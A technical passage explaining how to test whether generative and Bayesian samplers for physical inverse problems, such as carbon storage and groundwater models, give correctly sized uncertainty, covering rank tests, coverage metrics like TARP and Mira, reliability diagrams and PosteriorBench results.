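Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, has the same limitation. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) therefore pairs it with a measure of scale, which sorts the cases into bins by predicted variance, compares that variance with the average squared error in each bin, and averages the relative gaps. A correct spread scores 0. If every standard deviation is 30% too small, the predicted variance is 49% of the true one and the score is $(1-0.49)/0.49$, or 1.04, while the rank correlation is unchanged. *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026) also reports both kinds of measure, using correlation to test whether the uncertainty is in the right places and coverage to test whether it is the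 right size.

A low correlation between spread and error is not evidence of bad calibration either. In the Gaussian example the correct spread is 0.71 for every measurement, so it cannot correlate with the error. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, pointed out that even a perfect ensemble of weather forecasts need not show a high correlation, and that the correlation should be larger where the spread varies more.

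The size of this effect is easy to work out for Gaussian errors. If the spread is exactly right, each error equals $\sigma$ times a standard Gaussian number. Let $k$ be the standard deviation of the spreads divided by their mean. Then

$$\mathrm{corr}(\sigma, |e|) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2 + 1 - 2/\pi}}.$$

This gives a correlation of 0.25 when the spread varies by 20% from place to place, 0.51 when it varies by 50%, and never more than $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, quote the same upper limit for perfect weather ensembles and say that correlations in practice generally do not exceed 0.6 to 0.7.

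The lowest PIS value, 0.36, is what a perfect Gaussian ensemble would show if its spread varied by about 30%. The highest, 0.85, can exceed the ceiling because the ceiling applies to Gaussian errors and many independent cases, whereas neighbouring pixels in one field tend to have correlated errors. The difference between 0.36 and 0.85 may therefore reflect the fields and sensor layouts more than the quality of the sampler. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* calls this perhaps the most serious flaw of the statistic, since it cannot separate an ensemble's reliability from the behaviour of the physical system.

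### What a narrow spread does to a small probability

In the earlier example of a Gaussian peak pressure, a spread 20% too narrow cut the reported risk from 1% to 0.2%. If the spread is 30% too narrow, the limit appears to be $2.33/0.7 = 3.32$ standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.33, and the reported risk falls to about 0.04%.

| True failure probability | Reported probability | Understated by a factor of |
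|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.04% | 22 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005% | 200 |

The same sampler's 95% intervals would contain the truth 83% of the time. An engineer might accept that for a map of the subsurface, but the sampler's estimate of the probability of a 1-in-100 failure is off by a factor of 22, and the error is larger for rarer failures.

An ensemble of the size used for PIS would give little sign of the problem. With 200 samples and a true risk of 1%, a correct sampler produces no failures about 13% of the time, while the sampler with the narrow spread produces none about 91% of the time. An operator who saw zero failures could not tell which sampler had produced the ensemble.

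Overconfidence, meaning too narrow a spread, understates the risk when the mean is on the safe side of the limit and exaggerates it when the mean is past the limit. In practice the mean is usually on the safe side, because operators rarely propose an action they expect to fail.

### What the correlation is good for

Ranking depends only on the order of the spreads. If an engineer wants to place one more sensor where the field is most uncertain, multiplying every spread by the same factor does not change the chosen location. Yang and colleagues use their ensembles in this way, to compare sensor layouts by how much information each gives about the field. Their estimates in bits do depend on scale, since shrinking the posterior makes the data look more informative. But if the spread is too small by the same factor under every layout, their order does not change.

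The factor may not be the same everywhere. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026), a study of models that predict the forces between atoms, warns that an uncertainty scale learned from data can rank errors better than the alternatives and still be too narrow where the model extrapolates.

In a model of crack growth, the ensemble spread ranked errors well but was poorly scaled. In *Uncertainty-Aware Crack Growth Forecasting via Conditional Denoising Diffusion Models for Phase-Field Fracture*, Koda and Mallikarjunaiah (2026) trained a diffusion model to predict the next stage of a crack. This is forecasting rather than inversion, but the same ensemble checks apply. They drew ten samples for each of 200 test cases and flagged the 20 cases with the highest peak spread. Eighteen of those contained a large error. Since 23 of the 200 cases had such errors, a random pick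 of 20 would find 2.3 on average, so flagging by spread was about eight times better. The paper reports an 18-fold improvement because its own random pick found only one. Spread is still useful for choosing which predictions to check with a full simulation.

The spread was much less reliable as a measure of how large the errors were. With ten samples, an interval of one standard deviation either side of the mean contained the truth for 52% of crack pixels, compared with 68% for a Gaussian. Even a perfect Gaussian ensemble of ten would reach only about 63%, because ten samples give rough estimates of the mean and spread. With 50 samples, the figure for crack pixels rose to 60%. Over all pixels, it was 67.7% with ten samples, but this average combined crack pixels, where the spread was too small, with intact background, where it was too large. The crack pixels are the ones that matter for safety.

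Most of the ability of spread to rank errors also came from its extreme values. Koda and Mallikarjunaiah found little or no link between spread and error among the three-quarters of crack pixels with the lowest spread, but errors in the fifth with the highest spread were typically 80 to 125 times the baseline. Whitaker and Loughe had similarly expected spread in weather ensembles to be most informative when it is unusually large or small.

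### Why image-quality scores favour narrow samplers

Many papers score single samples by their squared error, or by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic version of it in decibels (dB). Let a sampler's output $X$ have mean $m$, and let $x^*$ be the true field. Writing $X - x^*$ as $(X-m) + (m-x^*)$ and squaring gives a cross term that averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - x^* \rVert^2 = \lVert m - x^* \rVert^2 + \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(X_j).$$

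The expected squared error of a sample is the squared error of the mean plus the total variance. A sampler can therefore improve its score by reducing its variance to zero, even when the data leave the field uncertain. In the Gaussian example, the correct sampler's expected squared error is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, while the overconfident one scores 0.51 and looks almost twice as good.

If the posterior is correct, the truth behaves like one more sample from it, so the squared error of the posterior mean equals the posterior variance on average. A single sample then has twice the squared error of the posterior mean, a loss of 3 dB. Averaging $N$ samples leaves $1/N$ of the variance term, so for a correct sampler the mean of eight should beat a single sample by $10\log_{10}(2/1.125)$, or 2.5 dB. Xu and colleagues report 23.79 dB for one sample and 25.82 dB for the mean of eight, a gap of 2.0 dB. A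 spread that is too narrow would produce a smaller gap, but their single-sample scores vary between experiments, so this is weak evidence.

Scores that measure shape can have the same bias. In single-step tests, Koda and Mallikarjunaiah's diffusion model misplaced crack outlines by up to 1.49 pixels on average, against 0.97 for an ordinary network that gives one answer. They attribute the gap to the diffusion model keeping several plausible crack paths. Even predicting no crack growth had a smaller error than both, at 0.95 pixels, so the test provides little evidence about either model's forecasts.

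Scoring the ensemble mean instead removes the penalty for variance, but then the score says nothing about the spread. Haußmann and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to the true distribution. One of them is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the sampler assigns to the truth. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and error $e$ it is, up to a constant,

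$$\log \sigma + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Lower values are better. In the Gaussian example, the correct sampler averages 0.15, the one that ignores the data averages 0.50, and the overconfident one averages 22.7. The overconfident sampler does far worse than the other two even though it has the lowest squared error per sample.

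## Coverage tests on simulated cases

Testing coverage takes many cases in which researchers know the true field. Real sites rarely supply even one, but a simulator can produce as many as the computing budget allows. Most coverage tests follow the same steps:

1. Draw a field $x^*$ from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Run the forward model on it and add noise, which gives measurements $y^*$.
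3. Give $y^*$ to the sampler and draw an ensemble $x_1, \dots, x_N$.
4. Record where $x^*$ falls among the samples.
5. Repeat this for $M$ cases and compare the record with what a correct sampler would produce.

A coverage test works even though the posterior is unknown. Drawing the field first and then its measurements gives the same joint distribution as drawing the measurements first and then a field from their posterior. Given $y^*$, the true field is therefore a draw from the posterior. If the sampler is correct, the true field and the $N$ samples are $N+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, so the true field should be statistically indistinguishable from the samples.

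A single simulated case cannot show whether a sampler is correct. In the Gaussian example from the first section, suppose the truth is 1.2 and the noise is −1.7. The measurement is then −0.5 and the correct posterior is $N(-0.25, 0.5)$. The truth lies 2.05 standard deviations above the posterior mean, just outside the 95% interval. A faulty sampler with five times the correct standard deviation would have included the truth in its interval. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) make this point with a similar example in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* and recommend testing over the whole prior.

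When the prior is a trained network, the true fields can be drawn from the network itself or taken from the original simulator. Using the network's own fields tests only the sampling procedure. Using simulator fields held back from training tests the network and the sampling together, which is closer to what a decision depends on.

The amount of computation depends on the sampler. For PIS, 1,000 cases with 200 samples each would take 10 million network evaluations but only 1,000 forward-model runs. If each case took as long as the carbon storage task in PosteriorBench, 200 cases would take five hours with the amortised sampler FunDiff and nearly five days with the guided sampler DiffusionPDE.

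### Ranking the truth among the samples

Simulation-based calibration (SBC), the procedure that Talts and colleagues introduced, reduces each field to one number $f(x)$ and counts how many samples fall below the truth:

$$r = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_n) < f(x^*)].$$

If the sampler is correct, this rank is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $N$.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the true value is 0.8 and the measurement is 1.4. The correct posterior then has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.71. A correct sampler might return the four samples 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.6. Two of these are below the true value, so the rank is 2. The overconfident sampler from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 0.10, might return 0.58, 0.66, 0.73 and 0.79, which gives a rank of 4. Over 1,000 cases, the correct sampler would produce each of the five ranks about 200 times. The overconfident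 sampler would produce ranks 0 and 4 about 440 times each, and ranks 1 to 3 about 120 times in total.

A histogram of the ranks shows what kind of fault the sampler has. A U shape means the samples are too narrow on average, because the truth too often falls outside their range. A hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope means they are biased. For example, if the samples are too low, the truth tends to get high ranks. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 cases per bar of the histogram. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses 1,000 cases with 500 samples each, enough for 50 bars by that rule.

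For fields, the choice of $f$ determines which errors SBC can detect. Ranking each cell separately would give 12,800 histograms in the carbon storage case, and all of them could be flat even if the samples had the wrong correlations between cells. For the earlier barrier whose ten cells leak together, a sampler that drew the cells independently would pass every cell-by-cell test but would put the risk of a leak at 9.6% instead of 1%. Ranking the largest leak in the barrier would expose the error. The theorem behind SBC covers any one-dimensional quantity, so engineers can rank the peak pressure or any other such quantity their decision depends on.

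Cell-by-cell ranking can also reject a correct sampler. *MIRA* (Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues, 2026) tested three generators of handwritten digit images, of which one was correct, one was slightly wrong and one ignored its input. Ranking individual pixels rejected all three, which the paper attributes to pixels that carry no information. Ranking random weighted sums of the pixels rejected the generator that ignored its input and did not reject the correct one, but it missed the slight error.

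A rank histogram can look flat even when a method has small faults. Talts and colleagues tested INLA, a fast approximate method, on estimates of average HIV prevalence in part of Kenya. The histogram from 1,000 cases looked flat, but a cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks. The bias arises where survey counts are close to zero. They judged the method good enough for Kenya, where national prevalence is about 5.4%, but inappropriate for a country where it is 0.1%.

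### Highest-density regions

For a field with many unknowns, a test can use regions instead of ranks. The highest-density region at level $\alpha$ is the smallest region to which the sampler assigns probability $\alpha$. The test counts how often the true field falls inside this region. To check this, researchers compute the sampler's probability density at the true field and at each sample. The true field lies in the region if at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples have a higher density.

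This requires a sampler that can evaluate its own density, which many generative models cannot do. A more basic weakness is that wrong samplers can have perfect highest-density coverage. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of them for Gaussian problems. In the one-number example, one such sampler draws from $N(y/4,\ 0.625)$ instead of the correct $N(y/2,\ 0.5)$. Its mean changes half as much as it should with the measurement, and its wider spread compensates for this.

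Over many cases, the difference between the truth and $y/4$ has a variance of exactly 0.625, so the sampler's intervals contain the truth at the stated rate at every level. The rank histogram of $x$ is also flat. But if failure means $x > 2$ and the measurement is 3, the sampler gives a risk of 5.7%, while the correct risk is 24%.

### Balls around reference points

Lemos and co-authors proposed a test in 2023 that needs only samples. They called it TARP, for Tests of Accuracy with Random Points. For each simulated case it works as follows:

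1. Choose a reference point, which is a field of the same size as the truth.
2. Draw a ball around it that just reaches the truth.
3. Compute the fraction of samples inside the ball.

If the sampler is correct, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of cases with a fraction of at most $\alpha$ should therefore equal $\alpha$, and a plot of this share against $\alpha$ should follow the diagonal.

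In the rank example, let the reference point be 1.1. The truth, 0.8, is 0.3 away. Of the four samples 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.6, only 1.2 is closer, so the fraction is 1/4. If the reference point were far below all the samples, ordering by distance would be the same as ordering by value, so 2 of the 4 samples would be inside the ball, matching the SBC rank.

TARP can detect errors in how cells vary together because the distance combines all of them. Lemos and co-authors proved that a sampler must sample from the posterior if it has correct coverage for every possible assignment of reference points to measurements. Real tests use a limited set of assignments, so passing one does not prove that the sampler is correct. An error in one narrow channel of rock can also have little effect on a distance summed over 12,800 cells, even if that channel determines whether gas escapes.

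### The Mira score

TARP produces a curve, which makes it hard to say which of two imperfect samplers is better. Sharief and colleagues designed Mira, short for Mass In Random Areas, to give a single number. Each region is a ball around a random centre, and one extra sample from the sampler sets its radius. If $n$ of the other $N$ samples fall inside, the region scores

$$\frac{n+1}{N+2} \ \text{ if the truth is inside,} \qquad \frac{N-n+1}{N+2} \ \text{ if it is outside.}$$

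A region scores high when the truth falls where most of the samples are. The Mira score is the average of these scores over many regions and cases.

The target value of 2/3 follows from a short calculation. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the sampler's probability inside the ball. Because a random sample sets the radius, $\lambda$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the sampler is correct, the truth falls inside with probability $\lambda$ and the region then scores about $\lambda$. Otherwise, with probability $1-\lambda$, it scores about $1-\lambda$. The average is

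$$\int_0^1 \left[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\right] d\lambda = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The lowest possible value is 1/2, which a sampler approaches when its samples never overlap with the truth.

Sharief and colleagues tested the score on a two-dimensional Gaussian problem with 1,000 cases. The correct sampler scored 0.668. A sampler with standard deviations 42% too small scored 0.614, and one with standard deviations 41% too large scored 0.694. A biased sampler with the right spread scored 0.545, so a low score can mean bias instead of overconfidence.

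These differences are small, so detecting them takes many cases. For a correct sampler tested on $M$ cases, the score's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{1/(18M)}$, or 0.0075 for 1,000 cases, 0.017 for 200 and 0.083 for eight. The score of the sampler that was 42% too narrow would be about three standard deviations from a correct sampler's expected score with 200 cases, but within the normal range with eight.

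Errors in the tail are even harder to detect. In another experiment, Sharief and colleagues thinned the tails of a two-dimensional distribution. Reducing the density to 40% of its value beyond a cutoff of 2 lowered the score from 0.663 to 0.603. Reducing it to 80% beyond a cutoff of 4 gave a score of 0.632, with an uncertainty of 0.024. They count the second result as a detection, but it is little more than one standard deviation from the correct score.

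### What tests have found since 2022

In 2022, Hermans and co-authors reported that neural networks trained to approximate posteriors were often overconfident. Many of these networks were normalizing flows, an earlier type of amortised sampler with a computable density. The finding helped make coverage tests a standard concern in the field.

More recent results are better, though they come from problems with only a few unknowns. In November 2026, Remy and colleagues retested normalizing flows on four of the benchmark problems that Hermans and co-authors had used, with 1,024 to 65,536 training simulations. Ordinary training gave nearly correct coverage when they selected the trained networks carefully.

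Remy and colleagues also trained amortised diffusion samplers on three imaging problems: medical scans from incomplete data, objects that scatter waves, and the flow of a fluid. The samplers were strongly overconfident on all three, with Mira scores between 0.51 and 0.61. Further training of the same kind did not fix this, although adding a loss based on TARP widened the spreads. The imaging problems differ from the benchmarks in both size and type of network, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the overconfidence.

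Guided samplers have done no better, but there is less evidence about them. Sharief and colleagues tested five on images of black holes and on medical scans, with 50 samples for each of at most eight cases. On the black-hole problem, every score was close to 1/2, about two standard deviations below the target. On the scans, the best sampler scored 0.58. Sharief and colleagues call that sampler miscalibrated, but with so few cases a correct sampler could easily score that low.

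### How a wrong sampler can pass

A sampler that ignores the measurements and returns the prior passes many of these tests. Suppose a TARP test uses the same reference point in every case. The sampler's distribution never changes, so the ball $R$ that holds a share $\alpha$ of its samples never changes either. The true fields also come from the prior, so the share of them that falls inside is

$$P(x^* \in R) = \int_R p(x)\,dx = \alpha.$$

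Coverage is correct at every level. The same reasoning applies to highest-density regions and to the rank of any quantity computed from the field alone. Random reference points do not help if they are independent of the measurements, as those of Lemos and co-authors were.

The remedy is to make the test depend on the measurements. Sharief and colleagues tested Mira on a sampler that returned the prior in a problem with one unknown and little noise. With random centres, the sampler scored 0.6665, almost exactly 2/3. When they placed the centres close to the measurement, the score fell to 0.54. The truth was always near the centre, while samples from the prior were scattered widely, so almost every ball contained the truth and the average score approached 1/2. The score was low because the sampler's spread was too wide, so a low score no longer indicates overconfidence when centres are chosen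 this way.

Ranks allow a similar fix. Researchers can rank the mismatch $\lVert y^* - A(x)\rVert$ between the measurements $y^*$ and the forward model's output $A(x)$ for each field, instead of a property of the field. Samples from the prior would usually fit the measurements much worse than the truth does, so the truth would have a rank near 0 in most cases. Computing the mismatch takes one forward-model run per sample.

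Marginal coverage is the average of conditional coverage, the coverage for one set of measurements, over all measurements that the prior and forward model can produce. Coverage errors for different measurements can also cancel in this average. A sampler could cover the truth 99% of the time at half of all sites and 81% at the other half, and still have a marginal coverage of 90%. An operator with a site in the second half would then have a 19% chance of a miss, nearly twice the stated 10%.

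Remy and colleagues give an example of the fault that also shows how to detect it. In their example, there are only two possible measurements, $y_0$ and $y_1$, each with probability 1/2. The test uses balls that should contain the truth half the time. Rules A and B are two ways of placing the reference points.

| Placement of reference points | Coverage at $y_0$ | Coverage at $y_1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
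| Rule A at both | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Rule B at both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Rule A at $y_0$, rule B at $y_1$ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Rule B at $y_0$, rule A at $y_1$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The sampler is wrong at both measurements, but it passes under rule A and under rule B because its errors cancel. Using a different rule at each measurement changes the coverage at only one of them, so the errors no longer cancel. A correct sampler would give a coverage of 0.50 in every row.

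Each row must be checked separately, because averaging the two mixed rows gives 0.50 again. For the same reason, choosing a new random reference point for every case and pooling the results can hide the fault. Remy and colleagues prove that if the rules can place reference points anywhere, and can switch between them across any flat boundary in the space of measurements, only the true posterior passes the test under every rule. The proof assumes unlimited cases. Distinguishing 0.55 from 0.50 at two standard errors takes about 400 cases, and a test with many rules will produce some deviations of that size by chance.

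### Coverage near one set of measurements

The operator of a particular site needs conditional coverage. Nobody can measure it directly, because each simulated set of measurements comes with only one true field, and the same 128 well readings will never occur twice.

One solution is to group similar cases, for example by how much gas has reached the second well, and compute the coverage in each group. The estimates are then less precise because each group has fewer cases. If 200 cases are split evenly into ten groups, the standard error of a 90% coverage estimate rises from 2.1 percentage points to 6.7. A regression can estimate how coverage changes with the measurements without dividing the cases into separate groups. Zhao and co-authors developed a diagnostic of this kind in 2021.

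The local classifier two-sample test, or L-C2ST, trains a network to tell correct samples from the sampler's own, then applies it at the measurements of interest. The sampler passes if the network cannot separate them, so the result depends on how good the classifier is. Sharief and colleagues applied L-C2ST to 50-dimensional samples from a Gaussian and from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails but the same mean and variance. L-C2ST could not tell them apart. They report that Mira could, but its score of 0.646 ± 0.025 is within one standard deviation of 2/3. Neither result is clear evidence that the test would detect tails that are too thin.

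Researchers can also keep only simulated cases that resemble the real measurements. In the carbon storage study of Ju and colleagues, about 1.3% of fields from the prior matched the readings under a lenient rule, so finding 200 matches would take about 15,000 simulator or surrogate runs. The matching fields are approximate samples from the posterior, so researchers could then compare the ensemble with them directly instead of testing coverage.

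### Two applied tests

European grid operators publish how much electricity each zone generates, uses and exchanges, but these figures contain errors and do not add up. In *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone*, Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026) used a guided diffusion sampler to infer the true values. They tested it on four synthetic systems with 6 to 35 zones, built from European planning data, and drew 1,024 samples for each test hour.

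On all four systems, the 90% intervals contained the true value between 88.6% and 93.5% of the time. Coverage was less accurate at intermediate levels, which a check at 90% alone would not have shown. On the 35-zone system, the intervals at these levels were too wide, and coverage was up to 14 percentage points too high. The average 90% interval on that system was 347 megawatts wide, compared with 284 megawatts for a simpler method with a Gaussian prior, which had coverage close to the stated levels.

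The true values in the test came from simulated operation of the grid, not from the learned prior, so the test could reveal errors in the prior as well as in the sampling. But Pirlet and colleagues checked one quantity at a time, so the result does not establish that the samples give the right probabilities for joint events, such as a shortage in several zones at once.

Weiland and Hennig (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws*, tested estimates of where a contaminant enters groundwater. Their method computes a Gaussian posterior directly instead of using a generative sampler, but its coverage can be tested the same way. They first used ten cases to set the overall size of the posterior's spread. They then created 200 other random cases for the test, each with two sources and ten noisy readings of the concentration.

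For the concentration, the 50% intervals contained the truth 59% of the time and the 95% intervals 88% of the time. The posterior was therefore too wide in the middle and too narrow in the tails. With 200 cases, the standard error of the 88% is at most 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall from 95%. The truth fell outside the 95% intervals more than twice as often as it should have, even though the overall spread had looked right in the ten calibration cases.

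The intervals for the sources looked safer, with 80% coverage at the 50% level and 93% at the 90% level, but these figures are averages over the area. A map at the 95% level showed that coverage was close to the stated level near the edges and slightly too low in the interior, where the sources were. Weiland and Hennig warn against relying on such uncertainties in safety-critical settings without independent validation.

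### Testing the failure probability itself

A reliability diagram tests the failure probability that an operator would use. For each simulated case, researchers run the planned action on the true field and record whether it fails. They then run the same action on every sample to compute the stated failure probability. They group cases with similar stated probabilities and plot the share of each group that failed against the group's average stated probability. Points above the diagonal mean that the sampler understates the risk.

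This can reveal faults that ranks and intervals miss. The sampler that draws from $N(y/4,\ 0.625)$ has a flat rank histogram and correct coverage at every level. If failure means $x > 2$, its reliability diagram is far from the diagonal:

| Stated failure probability | Share of cases that fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 49% |

The figure at 1% is close to correct only by coincidence. The stated risk averages 1.0% over all cases, but 2.3% of them fail.

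A sampler that returns the prior still passes this test. It gives every case a failure probability of 2.3%, which is also the overall failure rate, so its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Researchers should therefore also check whether the predicted probabilities vary from case to case, and whether they score better under a proper scoring rule than predicting the overall failure rate every time.

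The diagram needs many simulations of the action. For example, 1,000 cases with 200 samples each require 200,000 runs for the samples and 1,000 for the true fields. A surrogate can simulate the samples, but the full simulator should be used for the true fields. If the surrogate did both, its errors would affect the truth and the samples alike, and the test could miss them. Even with the full simulator, the test does not detect differences between the real site and the simulator.

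### How many cases and samples a test needs

If the true coverage is $c$, the observed coverage in $M$ independent cases has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{M}}.$$

If a correct sampler's 90% intervals are tested on 200 simulated cases, the measured coverage has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points and will usually fall between 86% and 94%. Testing thousands of cells in each case adds less precision than the number of cells suggests, because errors in neighbouring cells tend to occur together.

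The next table shows how well a test with 200 cases can detect a Gaussian spread that is too narrow, and how the same fault changes the estimated failure probability when the true value is 1%.

| Spread too narrow by | Coverage of 95% intervals | Shortfall in standard errors | Stated risk when the true risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 1.8 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 88% | 4.3 | 0.2% |
| 30% | 83% | 7.8 | 0.04% |

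A test of this size would detect the two larger faults but could easily miss the smallest, which halves the stated risk. With 1,000 cases, the shortfall in the first row would be four standard errors.

The number of samples per case also limits how finely risk can be estimated. With 32 samples, the smallest nonzero estimate of the failure probability is 1/32, or 3.1%. Suppose every case has a true risk of 1% and the sampler is perfect. About 73% of the ensembles would contain no failures and 23% would contain one, so the diagram would have one group at 0% and another at 3.1%. Cases in both groups would fail 1% of the time, so the perfect sampler would look miscalibrated. Adding cases would not help, because the error comes from the size of the ensembles.

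Failures are also rare among the true fields. About 1,000 cases with a stated risk of 1% would yield only about ten failures, with a standard deviation of about three. If only one simulated case in ten has a stated risk near 1%, getting those 1,000 takes 10,000 cases in total. For PIS, with 200 samples per case, that would mean 100 million network evaluations.

Adjusting the action in each case makes better use of the simulations. In the carbon storage example, researchers could find the injection rate at which the ensemble's failure probability is 1%, then simulate injection at that rate into the true field. Every case would then have a stated risk of 1%, so 1,000 cases should produce about ten failures if the stated risk is accurate. If none of the first 300 cases failed, the failure rate at the chosen injection rates would be below about 1% with 95% confidence.

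## Comparing ensembles with a known posterior

A coverage test has only one true field for each set of measurements, so it evaluates a sampler across many cases. With a reference posterior, researchers can check a single case. They obtain the posterior for that case, as a formula or a large set of samples, by a slow method they trust, and compare the faster sampler's ensemble with it.

Comparing an ensemble only with the true field can be misleading, even when that field is known exactly. In *A benchmark for the Bayesian inversion of coefficients in partial differential equations*, Aristoff and Bangerth (2021) simulated a membrane that sags under a uniform load, and inferred the stiffness of its 64 square patches from 169 readings of the sag. No patch had a true stiffness above 10, but the correct posterior mean exceeded 200 for several patches. Very stiff patches hardly bend, whatever their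 exact stiffness, so the posterior there stays close to the prior, whose mean was about 400. A sampler that returned 10 for those patches would therefore match the true field but misrepresent the posterior.

### Building the reference

The cheapest reference is a formula. If the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $C$, the forward model is a matrix $A$ and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then the posterior is Gaussian with

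$$\Sigma = \left(C^{-1} + \frac{A^\top A}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad m = \frac{\Sigma A^\top y}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\Sigma$ is its covariance and $m$ its mean. Setting $C$, $A$ and $\sigma$ to 1 gives the $N(y/2, 1/2)$ of the first section. A prior that mixes several Gaussians also has an exact solution.

Such tests tend to be too easy. In *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) point out that the tails of a Gaussian mixture fall off as fast as those of its widest component, so a good result on a mixture can overstate a sampler's quality on problems where extreme values are common. Their benchmark instead uses random signals with heavy-tailed jumps, though it covers only linear forward models. They draw reference samples by Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that is fast on these signals and redraws one group of variables at a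 time from its exact distribution given the others.

For nonlinear physics, general MCMC can take an enormous amount of computing. Aristoff and Bangerth ran 2,000 random walks of 100 million steps each, which took about 30 years of processor time even though one forward-model run took only about five milliseconds. Neighbouring steps were so alike that it took roughly 10,000 of them to produce one independent sample. Their membrane and sensors were symmetric about a diagonal, so they could check the results by confirming that mirror-image patches had the same posterior mean. They noticed this only after the runs had used several years of processor time.

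Rejection sampling, the accept-or-reject method from the first section, is simpler. It keeps each field drawn from the prior with probability

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y - A(x)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The density of the kept fields is proportional to the prior times this probability, so by Bayes' rule it is the posterior. The kept fields are independent, but there may be very few of them. In the one-number example with $y=2$, the rule keeps 26% of the draws. With ten independent unknowns, each with its own reading of 2, it keeps $0.26^{10}$, or about one in 700,000. When measurements of a complicated field are precise, researchers must therefore either simulate a very large number of candidates or accept a looser match.

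### The tasks and solvers in PosteriorBench

PosteriorBench, which Yao and colleagues released in September 2026, applies this approach to four physical problems:

- **Darcy flow.** The unknown is the permeability of a porous material with two phases, one four times as permeable as the other. The data are fluid pressures at scattered sensors.
- **Poisson source recovery.** The unknown is a smooth source, such as a distribution of electric charge, and sensors measure the potential it creates. The smoothness of the source varies from case to case.
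- **Carbon storage.** This is the two-well problem from the first section.
- **Light transport.** The unknown is the density of a two-layer material that scatters light, such as cloud or tissue. The data are coarse or scattered measurements of the light it reflects and transmits.

The fields have about 4,000 to 16,000 unknowns. For each case, Yao and colleagues keep about 100 candidate fields whose mismatch with the readings is within three noise standard deviations, and give better-fitting fields more weight.

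They tested eight solvers. FunDPS, Fun-DDPS, DDIS and DiffusionPDE are guided diffusion samplers. Ju and colleagues developed Fun-DDPS for carbon storage. FunDiff is an amortised flow sampler. ECI-sampling also uses a flow, but overwrites values in the generated field to force it to agree with the readings. ES-MDA is an ensemble Kalman method. MC dropout uses an ordinary network that predicts a field from the readings, and runs it many times with random parts switched off.

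### Five measures of disagreement

Two of the five metrics compare the mean and standard deviation in each cell. Let $\mu_{\text{gen}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{gen}}$ be the maps of these quantities for the solver's ensemble, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ the weighted maps for the reference. The errors are

$$\mathrm{Err}_\mu = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{gen}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert \mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{Err}_\sigma = \frac{\lVert \sigma_{\text{gen}} - \sigma_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert \sigma_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

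$\mathrm{Err}_\sigma$ is 0.3 whether the spread is 30% too narrow or 30% too wide in every cell. An ensemble with no spread scores 1, and a score above 1 requires a spread more than twice the reference value in at least some cells. Even a perfect sampler would score above 0, because two sets of 100 samples from the same Gaussian posterior typically differ in standard deviation by about 10%.

The other three metrics use whole fields:

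- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares the average similarity of fields within each ensemble with the average similarity between the two ensembles.
- **Sliced Wasserstein distance** reduces each field to one number by projecting it onto a smooth random pattern, then measures how far one ensemble's numbers would have to move to match the other's. It averages the result over 128 patterns.
- **Spectral error** compares how much variation the fields contain at each length scale, which exposes samples that are too smooth or too rough.

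### What the solvers got wrong

The errors in standard deviation were as follows, with lower values better.

| Solver | Darcy flow | Poisson source | Carbon storage | Light transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIS | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| FunDPS | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Fun-DDPS | 0.42 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| DiffusionPDE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| FunDiff | 0.59 | 4.37 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
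| ES-MDA | 1.75 | 5.67 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| ECI-sampling | 1.50 | 8.72 | 1.53 | 0.39 |
| MC dropout | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The best score was about 0.41 on Darcy flow and 0.30 on carbon storage. An error of 0.30 would be serious if it came entirely from the ensemble's spread being too narrow, because rare failures would then look far rarer than they are.

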